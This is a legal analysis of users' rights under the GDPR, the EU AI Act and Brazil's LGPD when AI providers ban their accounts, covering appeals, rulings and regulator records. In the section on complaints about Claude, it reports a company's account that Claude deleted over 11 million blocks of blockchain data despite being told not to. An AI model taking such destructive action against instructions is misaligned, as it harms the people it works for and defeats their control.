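Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people an express right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems. A person can ask what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would be attractive to a user whose provider claims that an employee approved the ban.

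The weakness of Article 86 is that it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, in fields such as education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The list does not include software that enforces an AI provider's usage policy, so it excludes a classifier that flags conversations about malware, however much the user depends on the account.

The list covers some uses of biometrics, but it expressly excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. An identity check that compares a selfie with a passport photograph normally falls within that exclusion. It is less clear whether the list covers estimating age from a face. It includes systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics inferred from biometric data, and a user could argue that age is one of these. The provider would answer that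 the category is meant for characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

Even where Article 86 applies, it adds a right only if no other provision of EU law already gives it. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a user with a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR will usually have little need for Article 86. Jonas could not have used it in any case, because it did not apply before August 2026, five months after he lost his account.

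## Asking for human review

A user who is refused access can ask the provider to reconsider. Under the GDPR, if software alone made the decision and it seriously affects the user, they can insist that a person review it. Brazil's LGPD gives a right to review but no longer requires a human reviewer. Under both laws, users usually make the request through the provider's own appeal form, which may not lead to the review the law requires.

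### The three guarantees in Article 22(3) of the GDPR

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a provider that relies on the contract or on consent to let software make a serious decision must at least let the user obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

A provider can offer one of these without the others. An employee who rereads the file but skips the user's message has intervened without hearing the user. A form that passes the user's explanation to other software involves no human. The right to contest means little if the provider treats every ban as final. In the Ghent case, the lack of any way to object counted against Meta.

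The article doesn't set out a procedure. Under the EU guidelines, the reviewer needs the same authority and access to the data as a person involved in the original decision, and should also consider anything the user adds.

The one-month deadline in Article 12(3) covers these requests as well as requests for data. If Jonas asks for a review on 8 April 2026, the provider must tell him by 8 May what it has done, unless it has good reason to extend the deadline. If it decides to do nothing, it must give its reasons within the month and tell him that he can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. His account stays closed in the meantime, because asking for a review does not suspend the ban.

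The provider may reply that an employee made the original decision, so Article 22(3) does not apply. Jonas can still use the ordinary appeal. He may also be able to object under Article 21 if the provider bases its use of his data on its own legitimate interests. The provider would then have to show compelling grounds for continuing to use the data, which would at least require it to consider his particular situation.

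### A sound review, step by step

Suppose Jonas has received the adequate answer described earlier and knows that his client's private network made him appear to be in an unsupported country.

The provider should first assign his case to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, because people are reluctant to overrule themselves. The GDPR doesn't expressly require this. If software closed the account by itself, any employee can review the case, but if an employee approved the software's flag on 2 March, a different employee should handle the appeal.

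The reviewer needs the full file, not just the risk score. The complete log might show a log-in from Hamburg a few minutes before the foreign one, too soon for anyone to have travelled between the two places. For a ban over content, the file should include the conversations, because a summary may leave out the sentence that explains why the user was asking about malware.

Next, the reviewer should read Jonas's account and check it against the file. If the client's message is unclear, the reviewer can ask him about it. This step often matters most because the software never had his explanation.

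The reviewer must also be able to reopen the account. A company may reasonably require a second opinion before restoring a dangerous account. But if employees can confirm a ban alone and need a manager's approval to reverse one, busy employees have a reason to confirm it.

Finally, the company should send Jonas a reasoned reply stating which rule the reviewer applied, what they examined and why his explanation did or did not change the result. Article 22(3) does not mention such a reply, but without one Jonas cannot tell whether anyone considered his evidence.

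His request could read as follows:

> Your software closed my account on 2 March because it identified my location as an unsupported country. I contest that decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. Please assign the review to an employee with the authority to reopen the account. I was in Hamburg on 28 February and connected through a client's private network. I attach the client's confirmation. Please tell me which records the reviewer examined and why they accepted or rejected this explanation.

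If Jonas appeals before he has the provider's reasons, he should say that he has also requested his data and will add to the appeal when the provider responds. An appeal written without knowing the accusation is mostly a general denial, which gives a reviewer little to assess.

### How Brazil lost the human reviewer

The original LGPD, signed on 14 August 2018, gave people a right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". The requirement for a human reviewer was removed before most of the law took effect.

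In December 2018, President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, which had the force of law at once but would lapse unless Congress approved it. It created the ANPD and deleted the words "by a natural person" from Article 20. When Congress turned the measure into an ordinary law in 2019, it restored the human reviewer in a new third paragraph. Under that paragraph, the ANPD would have set the details, taking into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of data processing.

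President Jair Bolsonaro signed the rest as Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019 but vetoed that paragraph. According to the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), human review of every fully automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. It would also interfere with credit risk analysis, which could reduce lending to consumers, change its price, and even affect inflation and monetary policy. The economy and science ministries, the Comptroller General and the central bank had all recommended the veto. When someone requested the opinions behind the veto under Brazil's access-to-information law, the government replied that lawyers' professional secrecy covered them.

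The argument about startups is weak, because the vetoed paragraph required the ANPD to consider an organisation's size. The ANPD could have given a company of five people a simpler procedure than a bank. The concern about credit is easier to understand, since lenders make large numbers of small decisions and each review costs money. But the total cost depends on how many people ask for a review, and the veto message contains no estimate of that number.

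Overriding the veto would have taken the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators. The Congresso Nacional's *Veto Parcial nº 24, de 2019* (2019) lists the paragraph as set aside for a separate vote. In September, Congress overrode five of the nine vetoes to the law. It upheld the one on human review on 2 October, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company. Serpro concluded that another machine could now carry out the review.

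### Whether another machine can review a ban

Critics of the veto argue that review by machine makes the right to review worthless. If a provider runs the same classifier on the same records, it will usually get the same result, and Ana gains nothing by asking. Her explanation makes no difference unless the software takes it into account. The kind of credit-scoring program the government had in mind in 2019 could not do that.

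The argument is less decisive now. A language model can check whether a user's story in an appeal matches the log-in records, and may do so more consistently than a tired employee. People also tend to trust a computer's answer, as several participants in an ANPD consultation pointed out, so a human reviewer may simply approve the software's decision.

But a second model can share the weaknesses of the first, particularly if one company trained both. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, so using Claude to judge appeals could repeat the original misreading. Someone also has to decide what to do when a rule produces an unintended result. A provider can let software make exceptions, but it has reason to limit that power, because users would soon learn which stories win them.

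Merely repeating the decision should not count as a review, even under the current Brazilian text. Ana can argue that reviewing a decision means considering whether it was right, and that the provider cannot do that if it ignores what she has told it. The veto did not forbid human review. If the provider already has employees who review European appeals, she can reasonably ask why they should not review hers.

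### Technical Note 12/2025

ANPD (2025) published the results of its consultation on AI and automated decisions in Technical Note 12/2025. The consultation received 124 contributions, half of them from individuals and a quarter from private companies. About 56% of participants said they were answering for an organisation that processes personal data. The note groups the answers into points of agreement and disagreement. It is not the regulator's own position, so Ana should not cite it that way.

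The participants wanted human review to be meaningful, according to Furtado in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*. Several said that the reviewer must be able to understand the decision's logic and reverse the decision if necessary. The participants agreed that a person should review decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that the reviewer should be qualified to spot errors and bias. They also widely recommended human review as good practice where the law does not require it, and the note records the idea that such a policy could count in a company's favour in enforcement.

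They disagreed on whether the LGPD makes human review compulsory. Some pointed out that lawmakers had deliberately removed that requirement, so an effective automated review could be enough. One warned the ANPD against creating an expectation with no basis in the law. Others wanted a person to review any automated decision that affects someone's life, however slightly. The companies' practical objection was that many processes run entirely without staff, and that adding people would be expensive and could make some businesses unviable.

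One contribution listed conditions for an effective review that closely resemble the steps described for Jonas. The reviewer should be impartial and have all the relevant information, and the company should set a deadline and communicate the result. The contribution added confidentiality and a further appeal.

Two other disagreements affect AI bans in particular. Some participants argued that generative models do not make decisions within the meaning of Article 20, because they only predict the next word. That may be a fair description of a chatbot's reply, but it is a poor defence of a ban, because if a provider lets a model's output close an account, the closure is the decision. Participants also disagreed about whether intermediate steps count as decisions. According to two contributions, they should if they influence a later decision, which would help a user whose account was first flagged,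 then put under stricter filters and finally closed.

The note is preparatory material for the ANPD's separate project on Article 20. Given that project's timetable, a final rule is unlikely before 2029. The draft with the 30-day limit for reviews could come sooner.

### Bill 2338/2023

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would bring back a right to human review for some decisions. Under the version the Senate passed in December 2024, a person affected by a high-risk AI system could ask for an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. The right to review would depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, so companies could argue about how much review they must provide.

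The bill might not help Ana even if it became law in that form. Its high-risk categories include areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, but do not expressly name software that enforces a chatbot provider's rules. She would have to argue that the service had become essential to her work. A recruiter's automated rejection would fall within the categories much more easily.

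The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, and any changes the Chamber makes would need to go back to the Senate. An adviser should check the latest text before relying on it. The bill was not law when Ana lost her account, and a later law would not normally apply to a decision made in March 2026.

Some participants in the consultation argued that the ANPD should hold back because the bill already dealt with transparency and users' rights, and regulating first would create legal uncertainty. If the ANPD followed that advice and the bill stalled, the question of the human reviewer would stay with the courts.

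### The 99 driver ruling

The most useful Brazilian ruling so far concerns a driver removed from the ride-hailing app 99. The Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on most questions of federal law, decided the case (REsp 2.135.783) unanimously on 18 June 2024.

The driver sued for reinstatement and damages. A court in Brasília dismissed the claim because 99's terms allowed it to remove drivers who broke its rules. The appeal court agreed and held that 99 did not have to follow any procedure before removing him. Velloso and Souza (2025), in *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo*, report that the man also said he had never driven for 99 and that a fraudster had used his data to open a false profile. The lower courts did not accept this, and the Superior Court does not re-examine facts. This is a good reason for someone like Ana to include all her evidence in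 her first appeal and, if she sues, in her first lawsuit.

The court applied the LGPD because the information that led to the removal was personal data. According to the STJ (2024) summary, it combined Article 20 with the principle that fundamental rights also apply between private parties. The platform must therefore tell a driver why it suspended the profile, and the driver can ask for a review with a right of defence. The court also considered how much drivers depend on these apps. According to Velloso and Souza, it cited a survey by Brazil's statistics institute in which 97.3% of passenger-app drivers reported a high degree of dependence.

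If a driver's conduct is serious enough to endanger users or the running of the platform, the platform may suspend the profile at once and hear the defence afterwards. The court's examples include sexual harassment, racism, theft and assault. If the platform considers the defence and still finds a violation, it may make the removal permanent, and the driver can go to court.

The man lost. The court found that 99 had told him its reasons after he contacted it, and that he had been able to defend himself "as far as possible", which is a modest standard. At least one later judgment has cited the ruling in support of a platform that notified a driver, ran its internal review and considered what he said.

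Velloso and Souza read the judgment as distinguishing two situations. In serious cases, a driver may be suspended before presenting a defence. In all other cases, the driver gets a chance to respond before removal. The second rule is not explicit in the official summary, but singling out serious conduct would have had little point if a platform could always suspend first.

Ana can use the ruling to demand a chance to respond and a better reason than "automated signals". If the provider suspected her of writing malware to attack a hospital, it could probably suspend her immediately. An apparent log-in from an unsupported country seems less urgent, although the provider might argue that serving users in such countries puts its whole business at legal risk.

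The provider will point out that she is a customer, whereas the driver earned his fares through the app itself. This difference weakens the comparison, but it is still relevant because she also earns money with her account and Article 20 mentions both consumer and professional profiles. A bigger problem is that the ruling guarantees review and defence but does not require a person to conduct the review.

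The ruling also did not end the disagreement among Brazilian judges. It comes from one panel of the court and does not formally bind lower courts in other cases. Velloso and Souza searched the decisions of all 27 state-level courts from January 2022 to January 2024. Some required notice and a chance to respond even where the contract dispensed with them, while others applied the contract. Rio de Janeiro's court had agreed to settle the question for its own judges but had not done so when the article appeared.

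### Anthropic's and OpenAI's appeals

A user banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out a form, after which the company's Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban. A user who has only been warned can dispute the warning by email, which is worth doing if it could later count towards a ban. According to the help page, replies are slower because of a recent launch and more email.

The table compares this procedure with the European requirements and the 99 ruling.

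| Part of the review | GDPR and EU guidelines | STJ ruling on 99 | Anthropic's published appeal procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Required | Not specified | A team can investigate, with no promise that a person decides each appeal |
| Chance to give one's side | Required | Required | Yes, through a form |
| Power to reverse the ban | Required | A defence can lead to reinstatement | Yes, as the reported reversals show |
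| Deadline | One month, extendable by two | None stated | None stated |
| Reasons | Required if the company refuses to act | The person must learn the reason for the suspension | Not promised |

The procedure could satisfy European law if Anthropic's staff handle appeals carefully, since the company can do more than its help page promises. Under the 99 ruling, the main weakness is the lack of reasons given to users. A Brazilian user who receives a vague notice can write to the company, but has hardly had a chance to answer the accusation if the appeal is then rejected without explanation.

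Some OpenAI users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user cucumberEl described losing an account four days after renewing a subscription held for more than three years. cucumberEl relied on ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for work every day, and wrote that every appeal was answered by an automated message upholding the decision without evidence or a specific reason. An OpenAI representative later asked for the case number in the thread, added a follow-up to the support case and closed the thread.

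An employee can read a file and then send a template, so a standard message does not prove that software decided the appeal. The thread does not include the outcome of the case. But the user could not tell whether a person had taken part, and in Europe the provider would have to be able to show that one had. A provider would also struggle to defend a system in which users can reach a person only by complaining in public. The Digital Services Act separately prohibits online platforms from fully automating their decisions on complaints.

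### Anthropic's appeal figures

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. About 3.5% of bans therefore led to an appeal. The reversals equal about 10.6% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans.

Neither percentage is an error rate, though a critic could quote the first as evidence that one ban in ten is wrong, and the company could quote the second as evidence that almost none are.

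People who appeal are not a random sample of banned users. Someone who lost a paid account and believes they did nothing wrong is more likely to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of spare accounts, which raises the success rate. A wrongly banned user may also lose a good case because they don't know what to answer, which lowers it. A reversal does not always mean the original decision was a mistake, since the company may have given the user a second chance or received a new document. Timing also affects the figures, because an appeal filed in late June may end in July, and some of the reversals may come from appeals filed in 2025.

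The 0.4% figure counts every ban without a successful appeal as correct. It also depends heavily on how many of the closed accounts belonged to fraudsters. If, hypothetically, 10 million of the 11.4 million closed accounts were fakes opened in bulk, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million.

Anthropic could estimate the real error rate by having new reviewers examine the full files for a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed. It would need separate results for paying customers, free users and bulk sign-ups, since Jonas could learn little about his chances from an average over all three.

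The work of reviewing appeals has grown quickly. The 398,000 appeals in early 2026 equal more than half the bans Anthropic reported for the same months of 2025. A team that could review appeals carefully in 2025 may now need many more people to do so.

The workload is large but manageable for a big company. Over 181 days, 398,000 appeals come to about 2,200 a day. Assuming ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 66,000 staff hours, or about 64 people working 40 hours a week for six months, not counting time for holidays and training. At two minutes each, 13 people would be enough, though that is hardly time to read a long conversation. At thirty minutes each, the company would need about 190 people.

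These numbers bear on the cost objection in the Brazilian debate. At ten minutes per case, reviewing every ban would take nearly 30 times as long as reviewing only the appeals, so a right to review on request would cost providers much less than a duty to review every ban. Providers can fairly answer that a better appeals process would attract more appeals, including some that fraudsters write with AI. They could use software to filter out obvious duplicates, as long as a person looks at any case that might be genuine.

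### Signs of a nominal review

The 42,000 reversals show that Anthropic's appeals sometimes work, but they do not show what happened in a particular case. A user should look for these signs that the provider reviewed a ban in name only:

- The rejection arrives within minutes, although the user attached several documents.
- It repeats the ban notice and ignores the user's explanation.
- A second appeal with new evidence gets the same text as the first.
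- The provider names neither the rule nor the facts it relied on.
- It will not say whether a person took part, or what authority that person had.
- The employee who approved the ban also decided the appeal.

The first few signs can have innocent explanations. An experienced employee may need only a minute for a clear case, and large companies use templates for most of their letters. What the reviewer saw and had the power to decide is stronger evidence, but a user will normally have to ask to find out.

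Jonas can make a token review easier to detect by including a specific fact that the reviewer has to address, such as the Hamburg log-in a few minutes before the foreign one. If the company replies only that the team has upheld its decision, he should write back once, quote the fact and ask whether the reviewer considered it. He should keep both replies with their dates and times. Ana should do the same, and because of the veto in Brazil, she also needs to ask whether a person or a program reviewed her account.

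## What has happened when people used these rights against AI companies

As of early December 2026, no supervisory authority or court appears to have published a decision applying Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 20 of the LGPD to an AI provider's ban. Not every authority publishes its decisions, so an unpublished one on ChatGPT or Claude may exist. The rulings that help Jonas and Ana concern X, Facebook, Uber and 99.

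People have tried, though. Most of the evidence comes from the users themselves, and the few official records concern related disputes, not bans.

### Complaints about Claude

Estonia's data-protection authority received a complaint about Claude in June 2025, though it did not involve a ban by Anthropic. According to Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *GDPR Complaint* (2025), an email exchange between the authority and a company called UltraTechAI, Claude ran a command while working in the company's code editor that deleted more than 11 million blocks of Ethereum blockchain data. The company said it had told Claude not to delete the data. It asked Anthropic for $8,485 the same day and reported twelve days later that nobody had replied.

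The authority declined the case on 4 July. It explained that it supervises the use of personal data, and that this was a dispute between two companies over business losses, which a court could decide. It also asked the company to write in Estonian or attach a translation in future. If Anthropic had closed an account in the founder's own name, the founder could have complained as a data subject.

On 2 November 2025, Rada (2025) wrote about an account ban in *Open Letter to the European Data Protection Board*, which was also addressed to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the US Federal Trade Commission. Rada, a writer and developer who had paid for Claude, alleged that Anthropic's software inserted text into the conversations falsely suggesting that Rada was mentally unstable, and that Anthropic later closed the account without a clear reason. The letter cites Articles 12, 13,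 15 and 22 of the GDPR. Rada asked whether Anthropic had attached psychological labels to the profile, and requested a data export, a refund and a public apology. None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly.

The letter relies on Article 3(2), which covers only people in the EU. This is a serious weakness, since Rada lives outside it and would have needed to link the data to an Anthropic establishment in Europe. The EDPB was also the wrong place to complain, because it does not decide individual users' cases. The question about labels was the best part of the letter, because a note in a user's file that they seem mentally ill would be sensitive health data.

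In 2026 a Reddit user called ZbigniewOrlovski posted a request for suspended Anthropic customers in the EU to come forward so that they could explore their legal options. PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces EU scrutiny over arbitrary account suspensions* is an AI-written summary with that post as its only source, though its headline suggests an official investigation. There is no sign yet that the post led to a complaint.

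A campaign called No AI Lockout demands clear reasons for bans, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data and a way to regain access. The GDPR already entitles many European users to the reasons, the review and the data, but the campaign cites neither the GDPR nor the LGPD. Its one documented case comes from California. In *The first story is personal*, Amy describes how her father lost a paid Claude account over "suspicious signals". Three to four weeks after he appealed, Anthropic confirmed the ban without naming the policy he had broken. Amy also says that he could not view or export his conversations. Anthropic may restrict exports after a ban, but a European in his position could still have asked for a copy under Article 15 of the GDPR.

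### A banned ChatGPT user's request for the reason

*Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the attempt closest to Jonas's. The user, nextfav, reports having paid for ChatGPT since January 2023 and built it into work for clients. Those workflows stopped overnight when OpenAI closed the account. nextfav suspected two possible causes: a job in which OpenAI's coding tool Codex had copied the structure of the user's own company website, and a publicly advertised coupon used the day before the ban.

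nextfav appealed and also made a GDPR request to find out the reason. By the user's account, OpenAI gave no reason in response to either, and finally wrote that it would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". An OpenAI representative on the forum asked for the case numbers, promised to have the matter looked into and closed the thread. nextfav has since stopped setting up ChatGPT for customers, because of the risk to their businesses.

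If this account is complete, OpenAI probably owed the user more, at least the personal data behind the ban. But the post does not include the request or OpenAI's reply, so it is unclear whether nextfav asked for a copy of the data, cited Article 22 or waited for the one-month deadline to pass. It is also unclear whether nextfav then complained to an authority.

### A question to OpenAI about Article 22

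An official record describes a complaint by a person, whose name the DPC has removed, who sent OpenAI an access request on 17 June 2023. The person asked for several kinds of data, including anything used to train OpenAI's models, and asked whether OpenAI considered any of its processing to fall under Article 22. Jonas wants an answer to much the same question, though OpenAI had not banned this person.

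The person was dissatisfied with OpenAI's reply and complained in October 2023 to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC handles cross-border complaints about OpenAI because the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland. According to the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), it first wrote to OpenAI about the complaint on 25 September 2024, almost a year after the person complained. Three weeks later, OpenAI supplied a copy of the data and explained which categories of data it had processed, who it had shared the data with, how it trained its models and how long it kept data.

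The person still objected that OpenAI made access too difficult and used their data for training. OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person and that a search for the person's email address had found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The DPC then asked the person to say by a set date whether they were still dissatisfied. It received no reply, treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the case on 9 May 2025, almost 23 months after the original request.

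The DPC recorded that the parties had resolved the complaint "in its entirety", but its detailed list of OpenAI's answers contains nothing about Article 22. OpenAI may have answered that question in a letter that the DPC did not summarise in full. If it did not, the question was dropped because nobody pressed it. Jonas should therefore keep his numbered list and, if an authority asks whether he is satisfied, reply in time and identify the items that the provider has not answered.

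### noyb's access complaints

noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, brings cases for individuals and has more legal experience than most banned users. On 29 April 2024 it complained to Austria's authority that ChatGPT processed inaccurate personal data and that OpenAI did not give access to the data. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the organisation's log of the case, shows that OpenAI replied to the access request in June, incompletely in noyb's view. In September the Austrian authority concluded that the case was not for it alone to decide. The DPC assigned the complaint to one of its units in January 2025. noyb had added no later step by December 2025, when it still listed the case as pending.

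In a separate complaint in Lithuania, noyb accuses an AI company that sells reports about people of ignoring those people's requests (*Whitebridge.ai*). Neither of noyb's two complaints concerns a closed account. Italy's long investigation of ChatGPT did not produce a ruling on these rights either. Chiara (2025) lists the articles that the Italian authority found in November 2024 that OpenAI had breached, and Articles 15 and 22 are not among them.

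### The complaints against Scale AI

The largest organised case comes from an AI company's workers rather than its customers. The American company Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform that pays freelancers to write prompts and rank chatbot answers. On 27 October 2026, noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that noyb represents one worker in each. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so there is no lead authority to take over all five complaints in the way the DPC takes over complaints about OpenAI.

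The workers object to advertising and analytics trackers that follow them as they work, to repeated identity checks by Persona, and to Scale AI's failure to answer requests for their data. noyb says four of them sent requests and received no answer, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Rijo's account of the grievances does not mention Article 22 or a worker who lost access to the platform.

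The complaints may still touch on automated decisions. noyb also wants the authorities to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Software that decides who gets paid work could fall under Article 22 even if it never closes an account. According to a ChatGPT analysis published in Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026), the workers sent their requests partly to learn whether automated decisions affected them. That would involve the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), but an AI-written analysis is weak evidence of what a legal complaint contains.

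An Outlier worker could lose access under the company's own rules. Popular AI describes an August 2026 notice that allows Scale AI to capture a worker's screen about once a minute on some projects. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. A suspended worker could show a serious effect more easily than Jonas, because Outlier pays the worker directly, but would still need to know whether software alone had imposed the suspension.

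Scale AI rejects the allegations as "unfounded and inaccurate" and says that it discloses its practices and requires consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). In its notice on screen monitoring, however, Scale AI relies on its legitimate interests and expressly not on consent. If software alone suspended a worker, legitimate interests would not be enough, because they are not among the three exceptions to Article 22. Scale AI would have to argue that its contract with the worker made the automated suspension necessary.

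The authorities had made no findings by early November. Any decision about Persona may interest Claude users, who can also face its checks. But a ruling against Scale AI or Anthropic would not automatically apply to the other, because Scale AI checks people who earn money on its platform, while Anthropic checks customers.

### The attempts side by side

An official record is good evidence of what an authority did but does not prove the complainant's version of the dispute. The only evidence of how the companies treated users is the users' own accounts, which the companies have not confirmed.

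| Attempt | Right relied on | Company's answer | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to OpenAI, June 2023, followed by a complaint to the Dutch authority | Access, with a question about Art. 22 | Copy of the data and general information | Closed by the Data Protection Commission as settled, May 2025 | Official record |
| noyb against OpenAI in Austria, April 2024 | Access and accuracy | Incomplete, according to noyb | With the DPC, pending in December 2025 | Campaign group's case log |
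| UltraTechAI to the Estonian authority, June 2025 | GDPR in general, over deleted data | None after twelve days | Declined, July 2025 | Official emails, in a third-party copy of the register |
| Rada to the EDPB, the DPC and the US regulator, November 2025 | Arts. 12, 13, 15 and 22 | None reported | None reported | User's own account |
| nextfav to OpenAI, undated | GDPR request for the reason for a ban | No reason given | Account still closed at the last post | User's own account |
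| noyb against Scale AI in four countries, October 2026 | Access, and limits on tracking and biometric checks | Denies the allegations | Pending | Campaign group's announcement and press reports |

### Brazilian lawsuits over closed accounts

In Brazil, too, there seems to be no published judgment about a ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini account. A user may have petitioned the ANPD without any public record of it.

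Brazilians have sued over closed accounts, but the cases that have surfaced concern Meta's services. TJDFT's *Acórdão Nº 1732967* concerns a WhatsApp ban for which the company gave only a hypothetical and generic justification. The lower court ordered the company to reactivate the account, and a small-claims appeal panel in the Federal District granted the company's appeal only in part. A small-claims judge at the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo applied consumer law to a dispute over a business's deactivated Instagram account.

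These cases suggest one reason why Article 20 of the LGPD, which gives people the right to have an automated decision reviewed, remains untested against AI providers. Brazilians who can ask a small-claims court to restore their accounts have little need to invoke it.

### Why there are no rulings on AI bans

Slow procedures explain part of the gap. The OpenAI access case took 19 months from complaint to closure and ended without a contested decision. At that pace, a complaint made in April 2026 would end in November 2027. But Anthropic was already banning accounts on a large scale in 2024, and courts can be quicker than authorities. Mekić got a judgment less than nine months after X restricted his account. If many banned AI users had sued in 2024 or 2025, at least one ruling would probably be public by now.

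More likely, few people made a formal claim. Of the banned users who have described their cases publicly, nextfav is unusual in reporting a GDPR request. Most others appealed through the provider's form and then complained online. Anthropic's and OpenAI's privacy policies gave them little reason to think of Article 22, since neither company acknowledges making the kind of decision it covers. A lawyer also costs far more than a monthly subscription. However, users whose requests succeed have less reason to post about them than users whose requests fail, so there may have been more requests than appear on the forums.

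Some potential claimants get their accounts back before they bring a case. *No AI Lockout* quotes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when the company received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3.3%. The share was about three times as high in the first half of 2026. When a paying customer sends a well-documented complaint, restoring the account is also cheaper for the provider than defending a test case.

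The DPC also encourages settlements, and considers complaints like the one about OpenAI "particularly suitable for amicable resolution". *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, by the campaign group Eko, criticises the DPC for asking a Norwegian complainant in April 2026 to let it record a two-year-old case as settled. The complainant refused. A settlement can give one person what they wanted, but it leaves the next user without a ruling to cite. Still, settlements cannot be the main reason for the lack of rulings on bans unless many more users complained than the public evidence suggests.

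Weak claims explain some of the silence. Some users had broken the rules, and others lost free accounts they could easily replace. But nextfav's claim looks fairly strong on the facts in the post, and so do those of other paying customers who lost tools they used every day for work.

The Data Protection Commission (2025) allowed Meta to withhold the precise reasons for a ban from a suspended Facebook user because disclosing them could have harmed other people, such as those who had reported him. The decision came six years after his access request. An AI provider could cite it against someone banned after another person's report, but it would help much less against Jonas, whose ban depended on his own log-in records.

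## Complaining and suing in the European Union

If the provider sends Jonas only the evasive answer and writes on 8 May 2026 that its team has upheld the ban, he can complain to a data-protection authority, sue the provider, or do both at once. The EU's Court of Justice held in January 2023 that people may use the two routes independently.

Jonas mainly wants his account back, but the GDPR is more useful for getting information. An authority can order the provider to answer his requests or to correct an unlawful procedure, which here could mean having an employee review the ban, though the employee might uphold it. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep a customer, so his most direct claim to the account is under contract law.

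| Route | Cost and time | What Jonas has to show | What he could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority (Art. 77) | Free, but often takes more than a year | Little at first, because the authority can demand the provider's records | His data, the reasons, a human review |
| Lawsuit under the GDPR (Art. 79) | Court fees and usually a lawyer; months or longer | An unanswered request, or a serious decision by software alone | The same, with penalties if the provider delays |
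| Contract claim in the same lawsuit | Adds to the cost | A contract, and a ban without a valid ground | The account |
| Damages (Art. 82) | As for a lawsuit | A breach, a loss, and a link between them | Money |
| Lawsuit against an authority (Art. 78) | Court fees and perhaps a lawyer | A wrong decision, or three months without news | A new decision, or any decision at all |

### How a complaint in Hamburg reaches Dublin

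Jonas may complain in the EU country where he lives, where he works or where he thinks the breach took place. Hamburg's authority is the obvious choice, but if the case crosses borders, the lead authority takes charge. This is the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment.

For the two best-known providers, that country is probably Ireland. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI Ireland Ltd provides the service to people in the European Economic Area. Ireland's DPC already handles complaints about it. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the customer's contract is with Anthropic Ireland, Limited. That company is also the controller for European users, according to the May 2026 privacy policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *EEA data controller is Anthropic Ireland Limited* (2026).

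In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB took the view that a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about the data and can have them carried out. An Irish subsidiary alone therefore does not make the Irish authority the lead. If only staff in San Francisco decide how the software bans people, Jonas could argue that there is no lead authority and that Hamburg's authority should handle the case. He might then avoid the wait for Dublin, but the authorities could also spend months arguing about who is responsible.

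In the usual procedure, the DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. If they uphold the complaint, the DPC issues the decision against the company. If they reject it, the authority that received the complaint issues the rejection, so Jonas could challenge it in a German court without hiring an Irish lawyer.

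### Where complaints stall

Some complaints fail at the start because the person never wrote to the company. For example, an authority can't find that a provider ignored an access request if nobody sent one. Jonas has his email of 4 March as evidence of his request, though he would not need it to argue that software should never have taken the decision alone.

Transferring a complaint to Ireland can take much longer than the paperwork requires, as it did with the access complaint against OpenAI. Complaints can also stall near the end, when other authorities dispute the scope or legal reasoning of the lead authority's draft decision.

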